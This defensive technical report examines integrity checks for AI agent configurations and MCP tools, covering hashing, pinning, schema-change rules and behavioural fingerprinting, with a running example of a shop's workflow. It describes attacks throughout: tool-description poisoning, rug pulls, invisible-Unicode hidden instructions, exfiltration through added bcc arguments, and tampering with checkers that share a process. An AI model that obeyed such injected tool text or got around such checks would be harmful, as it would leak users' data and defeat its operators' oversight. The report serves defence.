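8. Block the workflow, or ask a person to approve the new version.

Choosing which fields to include takes the most judgement. Counters and timestamps change constantly, so including them would make every check fail. The shop should also leave out the values of its passwords and tokens, because it replaces them regularly. It should still record which credentials each step uses and what their scopes allow.

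For packages, the shop should hash the installed files, not just the line that requests them. A request for the latest version can stay the same while the code it installs changes. *Scanning the Harness* (2026), a study of coding-agent configurations, makes this point about unpinned packages. It reports findings in 24.5% of setups with MCP servers, which makes version pinning a priority when reviewing them.

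A program reads `{"name": "send_email", "version": 2}` and `{"version":2,"name":"send_email"}` as the same data, but their bytes differ, and so do their hashes. Canonical JSON avoids this by putting the keys in a fixed order and standardising the spacing. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports a test in which a lockfile generator using this method ran twice on each of ten agent configurations. The two outputs were byte-for-byte identical every time. This shows that the generator does not cause false alarms when nothing has changed, but the test did not include any attacks.

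Prompts need lighter treatment, because the model may react to differences that a JSON parser would ignore. The system in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) standardises only line endings, leading tabs, trailing spaces and blank lines, and leaves code blocks alone. A canonicaliser that removes too much can hide an attack. In Pillar Security's rules-file demonstration, the hostile instructions consisted of invisible Unicode characters. If the shop's software stripped those characters before hashing but gave the model the original file, the poisoned file would have the same hash as the clean one. It is safest to give the model the canonical text itself, as Madatha's system does by normalising each agent definition before converting it for a particular code editor.

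A similar mistake can occur with data types. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026), which presents an open-source governance layer for agents, describes an earlier method of preparing log entries for hashing that turned dates into ordinary text. A date and text with the same characters then had the same hash, so an attacker could replace one with the other unnoticed. KYA now labels each such value with its type before hashing.

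If the number of parts is fixed, the shop can combine their hashes by joining them in a fixed order and hashing the result. A folder needs more care because files can be added, removed or renamed. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) sorts the files by path, writes each path next to the hash of the file's contents, and hashes the whole list. Without the paths, an attacker could rename a file and get the same final hash, as long as the order stayed the same. If a program loads every file in a folder, the fingerprint also has to cover the full list of files in it. Otherwise an attacker could add a new file without changing any of the recorded ones.

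### The shop's five hashes

The shop divides its configuration into five parts:

- h1 is the hash of the system prompt.
- h2 is the hash of the tool definitions.
- h3 is the hash of the workflow graph.
- h4 is the hash of the installed packages.
- h5 is the hash of the endpoint settings, meaning the addresses of the model and of any remote tool server.

The root hash is

R = H(h1 ‖ h2 ‖ h3 ‖ h4 ‖ h5)

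where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ means joining the values end to end. An employee reviews the workflow on Monday and stores R, the five part hashes and a copy of the configuration.

On Friday, an intruder inserts the "Format passages" node between the database search and the model. The next check produces a new graph hash, h3′, and a new root, R′ = H(h1 ‖ h2 ‖ h3′ ‖ h4 ‖ h5). The new root shows only that something has changed. The other four part hashes still match, so the employee has to compare only the graph with its stored copy, and finds a node that was not there on Monday.

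The shop could divide the parts further, for example by computing h2 from a separate hash for each tool. Cryptographers call such a structure a Merkle tree. Part hashes also let the shop respond differently to different changes. It might block the workflow if the model's address changes, but ask an employee about a new version of a package. The root is still a convenient single value to sign or to record in each run's log.

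| Change | Hashes that move | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder inserts "Format passages" | h3 and R | The graph has a new node and new connections |
| Someone edits the system prompt | h1 and R | The text is different |
| An update replaces the database client | h4 and R | The installed files are different |
| Someone alters the refund article in the vector database | None | The workflow fetches the article as data when a customer writes |
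| The operator of a remote email server changes its code | None | The server's address and tool definitions stay the same |

The first three rows assume that each setting belongs to only one part and that the attacker does nothing else. If the shop keeps its prompt in the model node's settings, as n8n allows, editing the prompt changes both h1 and h3. If "Format passages" comes from a new community package, h4 changes as well.

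No choice of fields would let the fingerprint cover the case in the last row, because the shop never has a copy of the server's code to hash. The shop can only test how the server behaves, which is less certain. Hashes of the approved help articles, kept outside the fingerprint, could still reveal the altered article.

Some systems measure how much a prompt has changed, as well as whether it has. Madatha's uses Jaccard similarity, which treats two texts as sets of words, A and B:

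J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The system scores a prompt against its approved version by dividing the number of distinct words the two share by the number of distinct words that appear in either. It rates the prompt as low risk if the score is at least 0.80. If the approved prompt has 100 distinct words and an attacker adds one new word, the score is 100/101, or about 0.99. Madatha acknowledges that such an edit would not raise an alarm, and that nobody has yet tested the thresholds against changes in agents' behaviour.

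An attacker may not need to add a new word. Suppose the shop's prompt includes "Do not promise a date. Do not share customers' addresses." Deleting the second "not" reverses an important rule, but the similarity score is still exactly 1 because the set of words is the same. The prompt's hash would change. Only a hash reliably detects changes, but a similarity score can help a reviewer decide which ones to read first.

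### Pinning approved hashes and blocking bad ones

The shop could instead keep a blocklist of hashes of known malicious files, but this is much weaker than pinning. An attacker can get past a blocklist by adding a space or a comment to the malicious file, which gives it a new hash. Pinning accepts only the approved hash, and with SHA-256 it isn't feasible to find a malicious file that matches it. Pinning also rejects malicious updates that nobody has identified yet.

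*Git Hash Chain Malleability* (Ginesin, 2026) shows that a blocklist can fail even when the attacker leaves the files unchanged. Most developers use Git to record versions of their code. Each version, or commit, has an ID that is a hash of its contents. If the developer signs the commit, Git includes the signature in the hash. But many signatures can be written in more than one valid way. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, a signature is a pair of numbers (r, s). If (r, s) is valid, so is (r, n − s), where n is a public constant. Anyone can therefore create a second commit with the same files, a valid signature and a different ID, without the developer's private key.

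Ginesin found similar methods for three other kinds of signature, and GitHub marked the altered commits as "Verified" in every case. A security tool that blocked a malicious commit by its ID would accept the altered copy. A workflow pinned to the full ID of a good commit would be unaffected, because the attack creates a new ID for the same files without changing which files the original ID refers to.

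The method could still cause false alarms if a fingerprint used commit IDs to identify code. If the shop refreshed its lockfile from an attacker's copy of a project, the ID could change although the code had not, and an employee would have to investigate. Hashing the files themselves avoids this problem. The signature's exact form does not affect what the code does, which is another reason to canonicalise before hashing.

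### KYA

KYA computes one SHA-256 hash over a canonical JSON record of the agent's definition. The record contains only fields on a fixed list, including the system prompt, the model, the allowed and forbidden tools, the required level of human oversight and the other agents this one may delegate work to. It leaves out counters, timestamps and deployment details so that the hash stays the same from run to run.

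Quadri describes these as 18 "policy-bearing" fields, but the paper lists 19. This matters a little because Quadri presents the explicit list as a way for auditors to see exactly what KYA monitors, and an auditor would have to consult the code to find out which count is correct.

To check an agent, KYA extracts the listed fields from the current definition, hashes them and compares the result with the approved hash. If the hashes differ, KYA uses the approved hash to look up the old definition and compares the two definitions field by field. The result, which Quadri calls a structural diff, lists the changed fields, such as `system_prompt` or the fourth entry under `tools`. KYA logs the diff and sends it to a person for review. KYA can therefore locate a change without part hashes, but only if the old definition is still available. Customers can also sign the hash of an approved definition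 so an auditor can later check who approved it.

Quadri names three kinds of drift that the hash does not detect:

- The provider changes the model, so the same prompt produces different behaviour.
- A tool starts to return different data.
- The documents that the agent retrieves change.

KYA would leave further gaps for the shop because its list has no field for the workflow graph, the model's address or the installed packages, although KYA considers an agent's dependencies separately when it scores risk. Unless the shop stored the model's address in the `model` field, an attacker could redirect all its traffic, as in the LangSmith attack, and the hash would still match.

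Quadri ran the software through nine stages on four database systems. One stage tested drift detection, and all nine passed on every system. This shows that the feature works on each database but does not show that it stops attackers. KYA's most prominent result is that it detected 89% of 1,200 adversarial probes. Those probes were hostile inputs, so the result does not measure how well the hash detects changes to a configuration.

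### Prompt registries

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a prompt registry for banks and other financial institutions. The registry stores every version of an agent's system prompt with its hash. Each time the agent runs, software hashes the prompt in use and compares it with the registered hash. If the two hashes differ, the system raises an alert and suspends the agent until someone reviews the change.

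Checking the prompt in use would catch an edit made directly in a cloud store, as in Velida's example of the health-tracking application. Narayanan and Nagaraj also propose scanning agents' configuration files after every commit and on a schedule, but a scanner that read only the code repository would miss such an edit.

The registry checks only the prompt, so it would not detect a new tool or a different model address. Narayanan and Nagaraj handle model changes separately. Their system regularly queries the provider for the current model version and suspends the agent when the version changes. This covers one of the gaps in KYA, if the provider reports its updates.

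The researchers tested parts of their proposal in a simulation with 17 agents. They examined how one agent's failure should affect the agents that depend on it, and whether a monitor could detect artificial changes in the agents' reasoning. They did not test the prompt registry.

### ATI

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) presents a system for agents that work with agents from other organisations. Before an agent's model runs, ATI checks the model, the function a particular search tool uses, and the SHA-256 hash of the system prompt against approved values. If any differs, ATI refuses the request.

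Of the designs discussed here, ATI has the most direct test results. Nguyen and Husain simulated a group of organisations and attacked the agents' configuration in three ways, with up to 75 trials of each attack. The trials used five models and five wordings of each request.

| Attack | Stopped without the configuration check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model | 0% | 100% |
| Replacing the search tool with a poisoned version | 81% | 100% |
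| Adding a hidden instruction to the system prompt | 27% | 100% |

Without the check, the attacks failed only when the agent's model refused to cooperate. The replacement model worked normally, so it gave the agent no reason to refuse.

ATI identifies the search tool only by the names of its function and the module that contains it, and does not hash the code. If an attacker changed the code inside the function but kept both names, as in the postmark-mcp attack, ATI would accept the altered tool. The perfect score for the search tool therefore shows only that ATI detects a change to the function or module name.

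### ETDI

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP in which developers sign their tool definitions and give each one a version number. The client first checks the signature, then looks up the version that the user approved. It asks for approval again if the version is newer, or if the version number is the same but the hash of the definition has changed.

For an older version of a definition, the published pseudocode logs a warning and leaves it to a policy whether to allow or block it. Blocking is the more cautious choice, because an attacker could bring back an old definition that has a known flaw but still has a valid signature.

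The signature stops an impostor who does not have the developer's key, but not a rug pull by the developer, who can sign the malicious definition as easily as the original. Asking the user to approve the new definition protects against a rug pull only if the user notices what is wrong with it.

ETDI also allows a definition to include a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of the requests it accepts and the responses it returns. Bhatt and colleagues argue that this would reveal changes on the server, but it would reveal only those that change the contract. In their example of a rug pull, a wallpaper tool starts searching the user's documents for financial information and uploading them. The developer could add this behaviour without changing the contract, so every hash would still match.

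The researchers published code to show that the design is feasible, but no measurements of how well it stops attacks. They also assume that the user and the client software are trustworthy. If a malicious package had already altered the client, the client could skip the check.

### When the fingerprint leaves something out

A fingerprint protects only the fields it covers, and a field is easy to miss. Hossen measured how often this could matter in software deployment, where a person typically approves one file but the process then reads others. Suppose a company approves a short script that creates the cloud resources described in a folder. Somebody who edits a file in that folder can give the software new permissions without changing the script's hash.

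In the histories of 20 public projects, Hossen found 542 commits that changed a file the approved process would read. In 296 of them (54.6%), the approved file stayed the same. These were ordinary edits by developers, not attacks. A single project accounts for 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. Hossen chose the projects because their approved files relied on other files, so the figure does not describe software projects in general.

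Hossen then showed how an attacker could exploit such a gap. In one project, the approved file contained rules for deciding whether a change was acceptable, while a separate settings file set how many people had to approve a high-risk change. Hossen changed that number from 1 to 0 on a local copy. A check on the approved file alone still passed, but a check on both files failed.

Agents can be inconsistent when asked which files they depend on. Hossen asked two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to decide which files an approval should cover and compute one hash over them. The hash was correct for the chosen files in 61 of 62 records, but in 16 attempts at the same deployment task, the agents chose five different sets of files. Two of Claude Code's sets included none of the 42 files that described the cloud resources. The resulting records looked as valid as the others because each contained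 only a name and a hash.

Hossen concludes that the checker should compute the hash itself and get the list of files from a source it can verify, such as the deployment tool's record of what it reads. Covering whole folders is simpler but leads to more requests for approval.

The shop faces the same problem if its system prompt is a template that loads the refund policy from a second file. A hash of the template would stay the same if the policy changed. It would be better to hash the prompt after the software has filled in everything except the customer's message and the retrieved passages.

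### When the baseline is already compromised

A fingerprint protects whatever version the shop approved, even if that version was malicious from the start, as hermes-px was. A malicious version can also become the baseline later, if staff approve a mismatch without reading the change or if a program updates the baseline automatically, as coding agents can do when they regenerate lockfiles.

Signing the baseline does not help, because the signature shows only who approved it. A matching hash from the supplier does not always help either. Madatha's system checks each agent definition against the hash in a central registry and cancels the installation if they differ. This catches a file altered on its way to the user. But if the attacker got the malicious definition into the registry, the hashes will match, as they would have for the compromised release of Amazon Q.

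The shop is more likely to catch a compromise if, before approving a configuration, it reads it, installs the packages on a clean machine and compares them with the original project's source code. It should also date each baseline and keep the old ones. Then, if a supplier later announces that a version was malicious, the shop can find out when it approved that version and which runs used it.

An attacker may also change the baseline after approval. To make this harder, Madatha's system stamps its lockfile with an HMAC, a hash that requires a secret key to produce. By default, the system derives the key from the lockfile's location on the computer, so malicious code running under the same user account can work out the key, alter the lockfile and produce a valid stamp. Madatha presents the stamp as protection against accidental damage, not against such an attacker. A signing key that only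 the organisation's reviewers could use would be stronger, but the published system does not yet support one.

### Changes between the check and the run

Even a complete fingerprint with a clean baseline can fail if something changes after the check. Suppose the shop's checker requests the email server's tool definitions at 9:00 and finds that they match. At 9:05 the client requests them again and receives a version the checker never saw, in which the definition of `send_email` includes the instruction to copy every message to an "archive" address. A malicious server might even detect requests from the checker and always send it the approved definition.

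The solution is to hash the exact copy the agent will use. The client can hash each set of definitions as it arrives and pass that same set to the model only if the hash matches. For files, Hossen recommends running the process from the snapshot the checker verified. In some development teams, a reviewer approves a change, but the automated process then fetches the latest version of the code by branch name, which may include edits the reviewer never saw.

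The code editor Cursor had a related flaw, CVE-2025-54136. Once a user had approved an MCP server's entry in the configuration, Cursor accepted later changes to that entry without asking again. Its developers fixed the flaw in 2025 with version 1.3.

In the simulation, ATI checks an agent's configuration only once, when a request first arrives. If that agent passes the request to a second agent, in the same organisation or another, ATI does not check the second agent's model, tools or prompt. Some rules still limit what the second agent can read from or write to a database, but the perfect scores against configuration attacks apply only to the first agent a request reaches. Nguyen and Husain say that a real deployment should repeat the check at every step.

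Repeating the check would take very little time. In tests, all of ATI's checks on a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds in total, most of it spent verifying signatures, while a call to a model usually takes seconds. That figure doesn't include hashing the system prompt, but a computer can hash a few pages of text in well under a millisecond.

### When the checker shares a process with the attacker

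KYA runs inside the agent's process, as did the monitor in the ATI tests. This makes installation simple, but other code in the same process can often alter the checker. A malicious plugin could replace the function that computes the hash with one that always returns the approved value, so the checker would report a match every time.

The risk is realistic because the MemTensor malware ran inside OpenClaw, where it could have interfered with a checker in the same process. Malicious community nodes could interfere with a checker built as an n8n node in the same way.

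If a separate program hashes the package files before the agent starts, a malicious plugin cannot interfere with the check because it has not yet run. The shop should therefore run its checker under another user account, or preferably on another machine, and store the baseline there. The checker also needs a way to stop the workflow, such as holding the token for the shop's mailbox and releasing it only after a successful check.

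A separate checker can still receive false information. If an intruder controls n8n, a request for the current workflow graph may return the one that the employee approved on Monday. Reading the graph directly from the database would be safer, but an intruder's code could load the approved graph and change it in memory. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that ATI has the same limitation, because it relies on reports from the computer that runs the agent and cannot detect false reports from a compromised one. They suggest using security hardware to measure the software independently, but their prototype does not include it.

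## Release histories and client tests: which changes should need new approval

Correcting a spelling mistake changes a tool definition's hash, just as adding a hostile instruction does, so an employee at the shop has to read every changed definition. Most changes are routine, so the employee will see many harmless alerts and may start approving changes without reading them.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of these requests were probably safe, but Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous ones. The website Hyrax reports that the testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published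 these figures to justify replacing many prompts with an automatic classifier. The prompts also concerned single commands rather than changed tools. Even so, an employee who has approved 50 harmless tool updates is unlikely to read the next one more carefully.

A rule that requires fewer approvals could therefore be safer than a stricter one, provided that the changes it lets through are harmless.

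### A tool that gained a choice of shell

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027), a paper accepted for a conference in February 2027, proposes such a rule. Its main example is Desktop Commander, an MCP server that lets an agent run commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit, and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 added a `shell` argument, which could be any text. A shell is the program that interprets a command, and two shells can interpret the same command differently.

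Every call that worked before the update still worked after it, but the agent could now choose a different shell. If a company had approved the tool along with a policy on which commands the agent may run, and had written that policy for the original shell, the policy would no longer determine what happens when the agent uses another one.

The same thing could happen to the shop. Suppose its policy allows `send_email` to write only to the address on the customer's ticket, and the supplier then adds an optional `bcc` argument for blind copies, perhaps because its other clients asked for it. The shop's policy doesn't cover `bcc`, so a customer could now send a hostile email instructing the model to blind-copy another address.

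Developers would consider both updates backward compatible. If S is the old input schema, S′ is the new one and [S] is the set of calls that S accepts, an update is backward compatible when

[S] ⊆ [S′]

The new schema accepts every call the old one accepted. This guarantees nothing stops working, but it doesn't limit what else the agent can now do.

### Testing for new authority

Ameur and colleagues use a different test. An update is non-amplifying, meaning that it gives the agent no new authority, when

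π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]

K is the set of arguments that carry authority, such as those that determine where data goes, whose account the tool uses or how a command runs. π_K[S] is the set of combinations of values that schema S accepts for these arguments. An update passes if the old schema already allowed every combination that the new one allows.

Before the supplier's update, `bcc` could have only one value, written ⊥, meaning the call omits the argument and the schema gives no default. Afterwards it can be ⊥ or any address, so the update fails the test. If the supplier instead made the subject line required, some old calls would stop working, but the agent couldn't do anything new, so the update would pass.

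The test uses the value that takes effect, even if the call doesn't include it. If the supplier changed the default of a `save_copy` argument from false to true, the schema would accept the same calls, but those that omit the argument would now save a copy.

It also compares combinations of arguments, because arguments can depend on each other. Suppose a tool requires either a file's ID or its path. If the developer dropped that requirement, the agent could make a call with neither. Checking each argument separately would miss the change, because either one could already be left out.

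Ameur and colleagues have the client decide which arguments belong in K, because a malicious server could label a dangerous argument as harmless. By default, their rule treats every argument as carrying authority, including harmless ones such as a limit on the number of search results.

When a server publishes a new version of an approved tool, the rule works as follows:

1. Suspend the tool if the server's identity has changed, meaning the command that starts it or the name it reports.
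2. Suspend it if the client's own list now marks an argument as harmless that previously counted as carrying authority.
3. Suspend it if the tool's hints have become more serious, for example if it no longer describes itself as read-only.
4. If the input schema is the same, keep the approval, even if the description has changed.
5. Suspend the tool if the old schema links arguments in a way that prevents a separate check of each one.
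6. Check each argument. Suspend the tool if an argument is new, has become optional, has a different default or may accept values that it previously rejected. Also suspend it if the schema starts to accept unlisted arguments.
7. Otherwise keep the approval and record the new schema in a signed log.

The client hides a suspended tool from the model and refuses calls to it until the user approves the new version, tightens the policy or rejects the update.

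The check for unlisted arguments in step 6 prevents a two-stage attack. A malicious supplier could first change `send_email` to accept any extra argument, then list `bcc` in the next release. The second update would appear to add nothing, because the schema would already accept `bcc`. The check suspends the tool after the first update.

Ameur and colleagues used the proof checker Coq to prove that a series of non-amplifying updates adds no authority overall. The proof assumes that each individual comparison is correct, but the software that makes the comparisons can be wrong. An existing library for comparing schemas missed 37 of 314 artificial cases in which the new schema accepted something the old one rejected. After the researchers added a correction and a random search for counterexamples, their checker missed none.

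The version of the rule that the conference reviewers saw silently accepted 27 of 330 artificial updates that added authority. The corrected rule accepted none of them, and none of 333 in a second set. However, the same program generated both sets, so both may miss the same kinds of update. The corrected rule also suspended the tool for 123 of 270 updates that added no authority.

### The cost of each rule

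Ameur and colleagues then applied the rule to real release histories from January 2025 to September 2026. They installed up to 20 releases each of the official reference servers and of 15 popular third-party servers on npm, and requested their tool lists. They obtained lists from 604 releases of 39 packages.

Tools' input schemas changed 1,197 times between consecutive releases. Of these changes, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of those (71%) widened the schema, allowing a value it had previously ruled out.

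Far fewer of the changes clearly gave the agent a new power. Two authors labelled a set of arguments by hand, and a third settled their disagreements. They concluded that at least 76 of the 580 changes added or widened an argument that carries authority. In 129 of the 580, a schema that had rejected unlisted arguments began to accept them. A server may ignore such arguments, but we cannot tell from the schema whether it does.

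The clearest cases came from a few packages. An automatic search for suspicious argument names flagged 84 changes, all in third-party servers, and 62 of them were in two packages. One of those packages, a mobile-automation server, added two file-path arguments to 37 tools. Because the sample was not random, it shows that such changes occur in popular servers but not how common they are across all MCP servers.

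The researchers counted how often each of several rules would have asked a user to approve an existing tool again:

| Rule | New approvals | What it accepts without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | Nothing that appears in the definition |
| Pin the input schema | 1,197 | Changes to the description or title |
| SchemaCaps, with every argument treated as carrying authority | 645 | Changes to the description or title, and schema changes that add no authority |
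| Backward compatibility | 617 | Changes to the description or title, and all 580 compatible schema changes, including the 412 that widen something |

For changes to existing tools, SchemaCaps requires 68% fewer approvals than pinning the whole definition. The releases also introduced 907 new tools, which need approval under every rule. With these included, SchemaCaps requires 1,552 approvals, 47% fewer than the 2,911 required by pinning the whole definition.

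SchemaCaps and the backward-compatibility rule require approval for similar numbers of changes, but mostly different ones. The compatibility rule requires approval for the 617 schema changes that broke old calls or might have done so. SchemaCaps accepted 394 of these because they added no authority, so only 223 changes need approval under both rules. A user who followed the compatibility rule would mostly review changes that give the agent no new power, and would never see the new `shell` argument.

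Even SchemaCaps may prompt users too often. For third-party servers, it would have required an average of 2.7 approvals per update, compared with 8.3 for pinning the whole definition. Ameur and colleagues did not test how many of these prompts users would find unnecessary, and they warn that 645 prompts could still lead people to approve without reading. A client could group the prompts by release, so that the user of the mobile-automation server would review one change to 37 tools instead of answering 37 prompts.

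Another test used argument names to decide which arguments carry authority. This reduced approvals to 413, but about a quarter of the arguments it flagged were harmless, and it missed at least 40% of those that mattered.

### The price of ignoring descriptions

SchemaCaps requires 1,359 fewer approvals than pinning the whole definition, mostly because it ignores updates that changed only a description or title, which account for 807 (59%) of the difference. But tool poisoning usually takes place in a tool's description. If the email supplier adds the "archive" instruction to the description of `send_email`, the input schema stays the same, so SchemaCaps keeps the approval and passes the new text to the model. It would also allow the rug pull in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration.

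An attacker could instead hide the instruction in the description of a single argument. The description is part of the input schema but doesn't affect which values the schema accepts, so the published rule would allow the change.

The shop could close this gap by also pinning every description. In the pilot, this would have raised approvals from 645 to at least about 1,450, which is at most 28% fewer than pinning the whole definition would have required. For a workflow with only a few tools, it is probably simpler to pin everything and use SchemaCaps to decide which alerts to read first. A company with hundreds of tools would benefit more from having fewer approvals, but it would need another way to check descriptions.

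None of these rules detects a change to the server's code that leaves the definition the same, as in postmark-mcp. In a staged test by Ameur and colleagues, such a change defeated every rule. SchemaCaps blocked all four attacks that widened the schema, while the compatibility rule blocked none. The agent was a script that always obeyed the attacker's instruction, not a language model, so the test shows whether the client blocks a harmful call but not how often a real model would attempt one.

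The researchers also replayed six real updates, including Desktop Commander's `shell` argument and a `webhookUrl` argument in Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages. Pinning and SchemaCaps suspended the tool every time, while the compatibility rule accepted every update.

### What clients do when a tool changes

Few users have any of these protections. In September 2026, Ameur and colleagues examined eight clients, software development kits (SDKs) and scanners. They ran four of them against a test server whose `read_file` tool changed during the session. The new version could read files outside its original folder and had an extra `webhookUrl` argument, but its name and description stayed the same.

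| Product | Evidence | Response to a widened schema |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's TypeScript and Python SDKs | Test and source code | Accept the new definition without comparing it with the old one |
| Vercel AI SDK | Test and source code | Does the same by default, but has an optional check that reports any change |
| VS Code | Source code | Links approvals to the tool's name, so they remain valid |
| Claude Code | Documentation | Refreshes the tool list, and its permission rules match tool names |
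| Claude Desktop and Cursor | Documentation | Unknown |
| mcp-scan | Test and source code | Gives no warning |

The researchers could determine the behaviour of six products, and none of them asks the user to approve a tool again after it is widened. The evidence for Claude Code is weaker because the researchers read only its documentation, which may not match what the program does.

The scanner mcp-scan, which Invariant Labs introduced to detect rug pulls among other attacks, had the opposite weakness to SchemaCaps. It hashed only the tool's description, so it would have noticed the "archive" instruction but not the new `shell` argument. It also used MD5, a hash function for which an attacker can create two different inputs with the same hash. This matters in a rug pull because the attacker may write both the harmless and the malicious description. The scanner's developers removed the feature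 in version 0.4.6. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for software that checks MCP traffic, defines a tool's fingerprint as a hash of both its description and its schema.

The clients' current documentation is consistent with the survey. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains how to approve a single tool, or every tool from a server, to run without confirmation. Users can clear saved approvals by hand, but the page does not mention approvals expiring when a tool's definition changes. If a user approves each call separately, the dialog shows the tool's name and arguments, so an unexpected `bcc` address would at least be visible.

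Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP* confirms that Claude Code automatically fetches the new tools when a server reports a change. In interactive sessions, Claude Code asks for approval before using a server listed in a project's shared settings file, but it can't show the prompt in unattended sessions, so it loads these servers without asking.

GitLab's client is stricter by default, because users must approve every MCP tool again in each session. This would give them another chance to notice a changed tool, but the frequent prompts could cause approval fatigue. With an optional setting, users can approve all of a server's current and future tools in advance.

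### What the MCP specification requires

The Model Context Protocol's specification of July 2026 does not require clients to ask for approval again when a tool's definition changes. It recommends that clients ask users to confirm sensitive operations and show users the arguments before each call. If the shop's client followed this advice, an employee could see the address in a `bcc` argument, but not an instruction in the tool's description.

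The specification contains two rules that make fingerprinting easier. Servers should list their tools in a consistent order, which avoids false alarms when nothing has changed. They also must not offer different tools on different connections, although the list may depend on the user's permissions. An honest server would therefore give the shop's checker and its agent the same list if both used the same credentials, but a malicious server could ignore this rule.

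An earlier version of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) includes the general principle that users must understand operations and explicitly consent to them. This could mean that a widened tool needs new consent, because the user agreed to something narrower. But client developers can't determine from this principle alone which changes should trigger a prompt.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires a client that offers one-click installation of a local server to show the user the exact command and get approval before running it. It has no equivalent rule for changes to a tool after installation.

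Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter* (June 2026) assigns the protocol's security group to consider whether a change after approval should count as a new version, a reason for re-approval or a security event. Its agenda listed the question as open, with no assigned lead. A separate proposal, SEP-1766, would add hash pinning to the protocol. It was still open on 1 May, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design document for software that monitors MCP traffic.

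### Text that the approver cannot see

Asking for approval again helps only if the user sees the same text as the model. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) examines how the two can differ. An attacker can start a tool's description with a harmless sentence and follow it with an instruction in Unicode characters that ordinary fonts do not display. The approval dialog would then show only the harmless sentence.

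Rashidi built a client and a malicious server to test eight ways of getting hostile text to a model, including tool descriptions, argument descriptions and error messages. All eight got the text into the model's input, and a simple keyword filter missed four. Only text written in invisible characters was missing from the version shown to the user. The client never asked for a second approval, even after a rug pull. The results were the same with three different server libraries.

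This experiment is only weak evidence about the clients people use. Rashidi wrote the filter and the approval view as simple stand-ins, and designed the approval view to remove invisible characters, so the hidden text was bound to disappear. Testing three server libraries adds little, because the client decides what to display and when to ask for approval. The argument that real dialogs have the same flaw depends on how fonts work, and Rashidi did not test it on any shipping client. The experiment also did not measure whether models obey the hidden text, although the coding assistants in Pillar Security's rules-file demonstration did follow invisible instructions.

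If the hidden instruction is there from the start, the employee approves the visible sentence, but the fingerprint covers the whole description. Every later check then confirms that the tool still matches text that nobody has reviewed.

If the attacker adds the instruction later, the hash changes and the shop gets an alert. But an employee who compares the old and new descriptions on a screen will see no difference, and may dismiss the alert as a false alarm.

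Rashidi recommends that clients either reject the definition or show a visible placeholder for each character the font cannot display. The shop's checker could do the same when it reports a difference.

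## Experiments on tools that keep their description but change their behaviour

Reading a tool's full definition does not show an employee what code runs behind it. The definition's hash does not cover a remote tool's code, so the supplier can replace that code without changing the hash. *MCP-38* points out that MCP gives clients no built-in way to check that a tool's implementation is still the one they approved.

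Scanners that read definitions have the same weakness. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a test of Cisco's MCP scanner on 1,907 sessions from a collection of tampered-server attacks. The scanner caught 15.9% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 16.3% of the harmless sessions, so it did no better than chance. It missed reworded injections and changes that affected only the server's logic.

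The protected hardware proposed for routers could also prove which program a supplier's server is running, although *The Proxy Knows Too Much* warns that this does not show the program is harmless. Without the supplier's cooperation, the shop can only watch what the tool does. It can record how the tool answers a set of test inputs, which is called a behavioural fingerprint, and compare that record with later answers to the same inputs.

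### How ProbeID compares answers

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method of this kind with a proven limit on its errors. The method can choose a trusted tool from several candidates with identical descriptions, or check whether someone has replaced a single server.

Suppose the shop also uses a remote tool called `shipping_price`, which takes a parcel's weight and destination and returns a price. ProbeID would work as follows:

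1. While the shop still trusts the tool, software generates many valid inputs from its schema, including extreme values such as the smallest weight, and records the answers. Chen and colleagues call this record the bank.
2. Before a later use, the software draws a secret random sample from the bank and sends those inputs to each candidate.
3. It canonicalises the answers by sorting their fields and removing those that normally differ on every call, such as timestamps and request IDs.
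4. It calculates how far each candidate's answers are, on average, from the recorded ones.
5. It chooses the nearest candidate, but refuses to choose if even that one is too far from the record, or if the second-nearest is almost as close.

The distance between two single values is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they are not. For an answer with several fields, ProbeID averages the distances of the fields and counts a missing field as 1. If `shipping_price` returns a price, a currency, a carrier and a delivery time, and an impostor changes only the price, the distance is 1/4. ProbeID calculates separate distances for the output, the status code and any observed change in the tool's stored state, then combines them:

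d = 1 − (1 − d_output)(1 − d_status)(1 − d_state)

A difference in any of the three therefore makes d greater than 0. The behavioural distance between two tools, f and g, is the average of d over all the inputs x that the software might draw:

Δ(f, g) = E[d(c(f(x)), c(g(x)))]

Here c is canonicalisation and E is the expected value. ProbeID estimates Δ from its sample.

### How many test inputs are enough

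A small sample can mislead, because an impostor may happen to answer those few inputs correctly. Chen and colleagues prove that the nearest candidate is a correct one with probability at least 1 − δ if

m > (2/γ²) ln(2(n + k)/δ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- m is the number of test inputs sent to each candidate.
- n is the number of tools in the registry and k is the number of impostors added to it, so n + k is the largest possible number of candidates.
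- δ is the highest acceptable probability of a wrong choice.
- γ is the margin, the least by which any wrong candidate's expected distance from the record exceeds the genuine tool's.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

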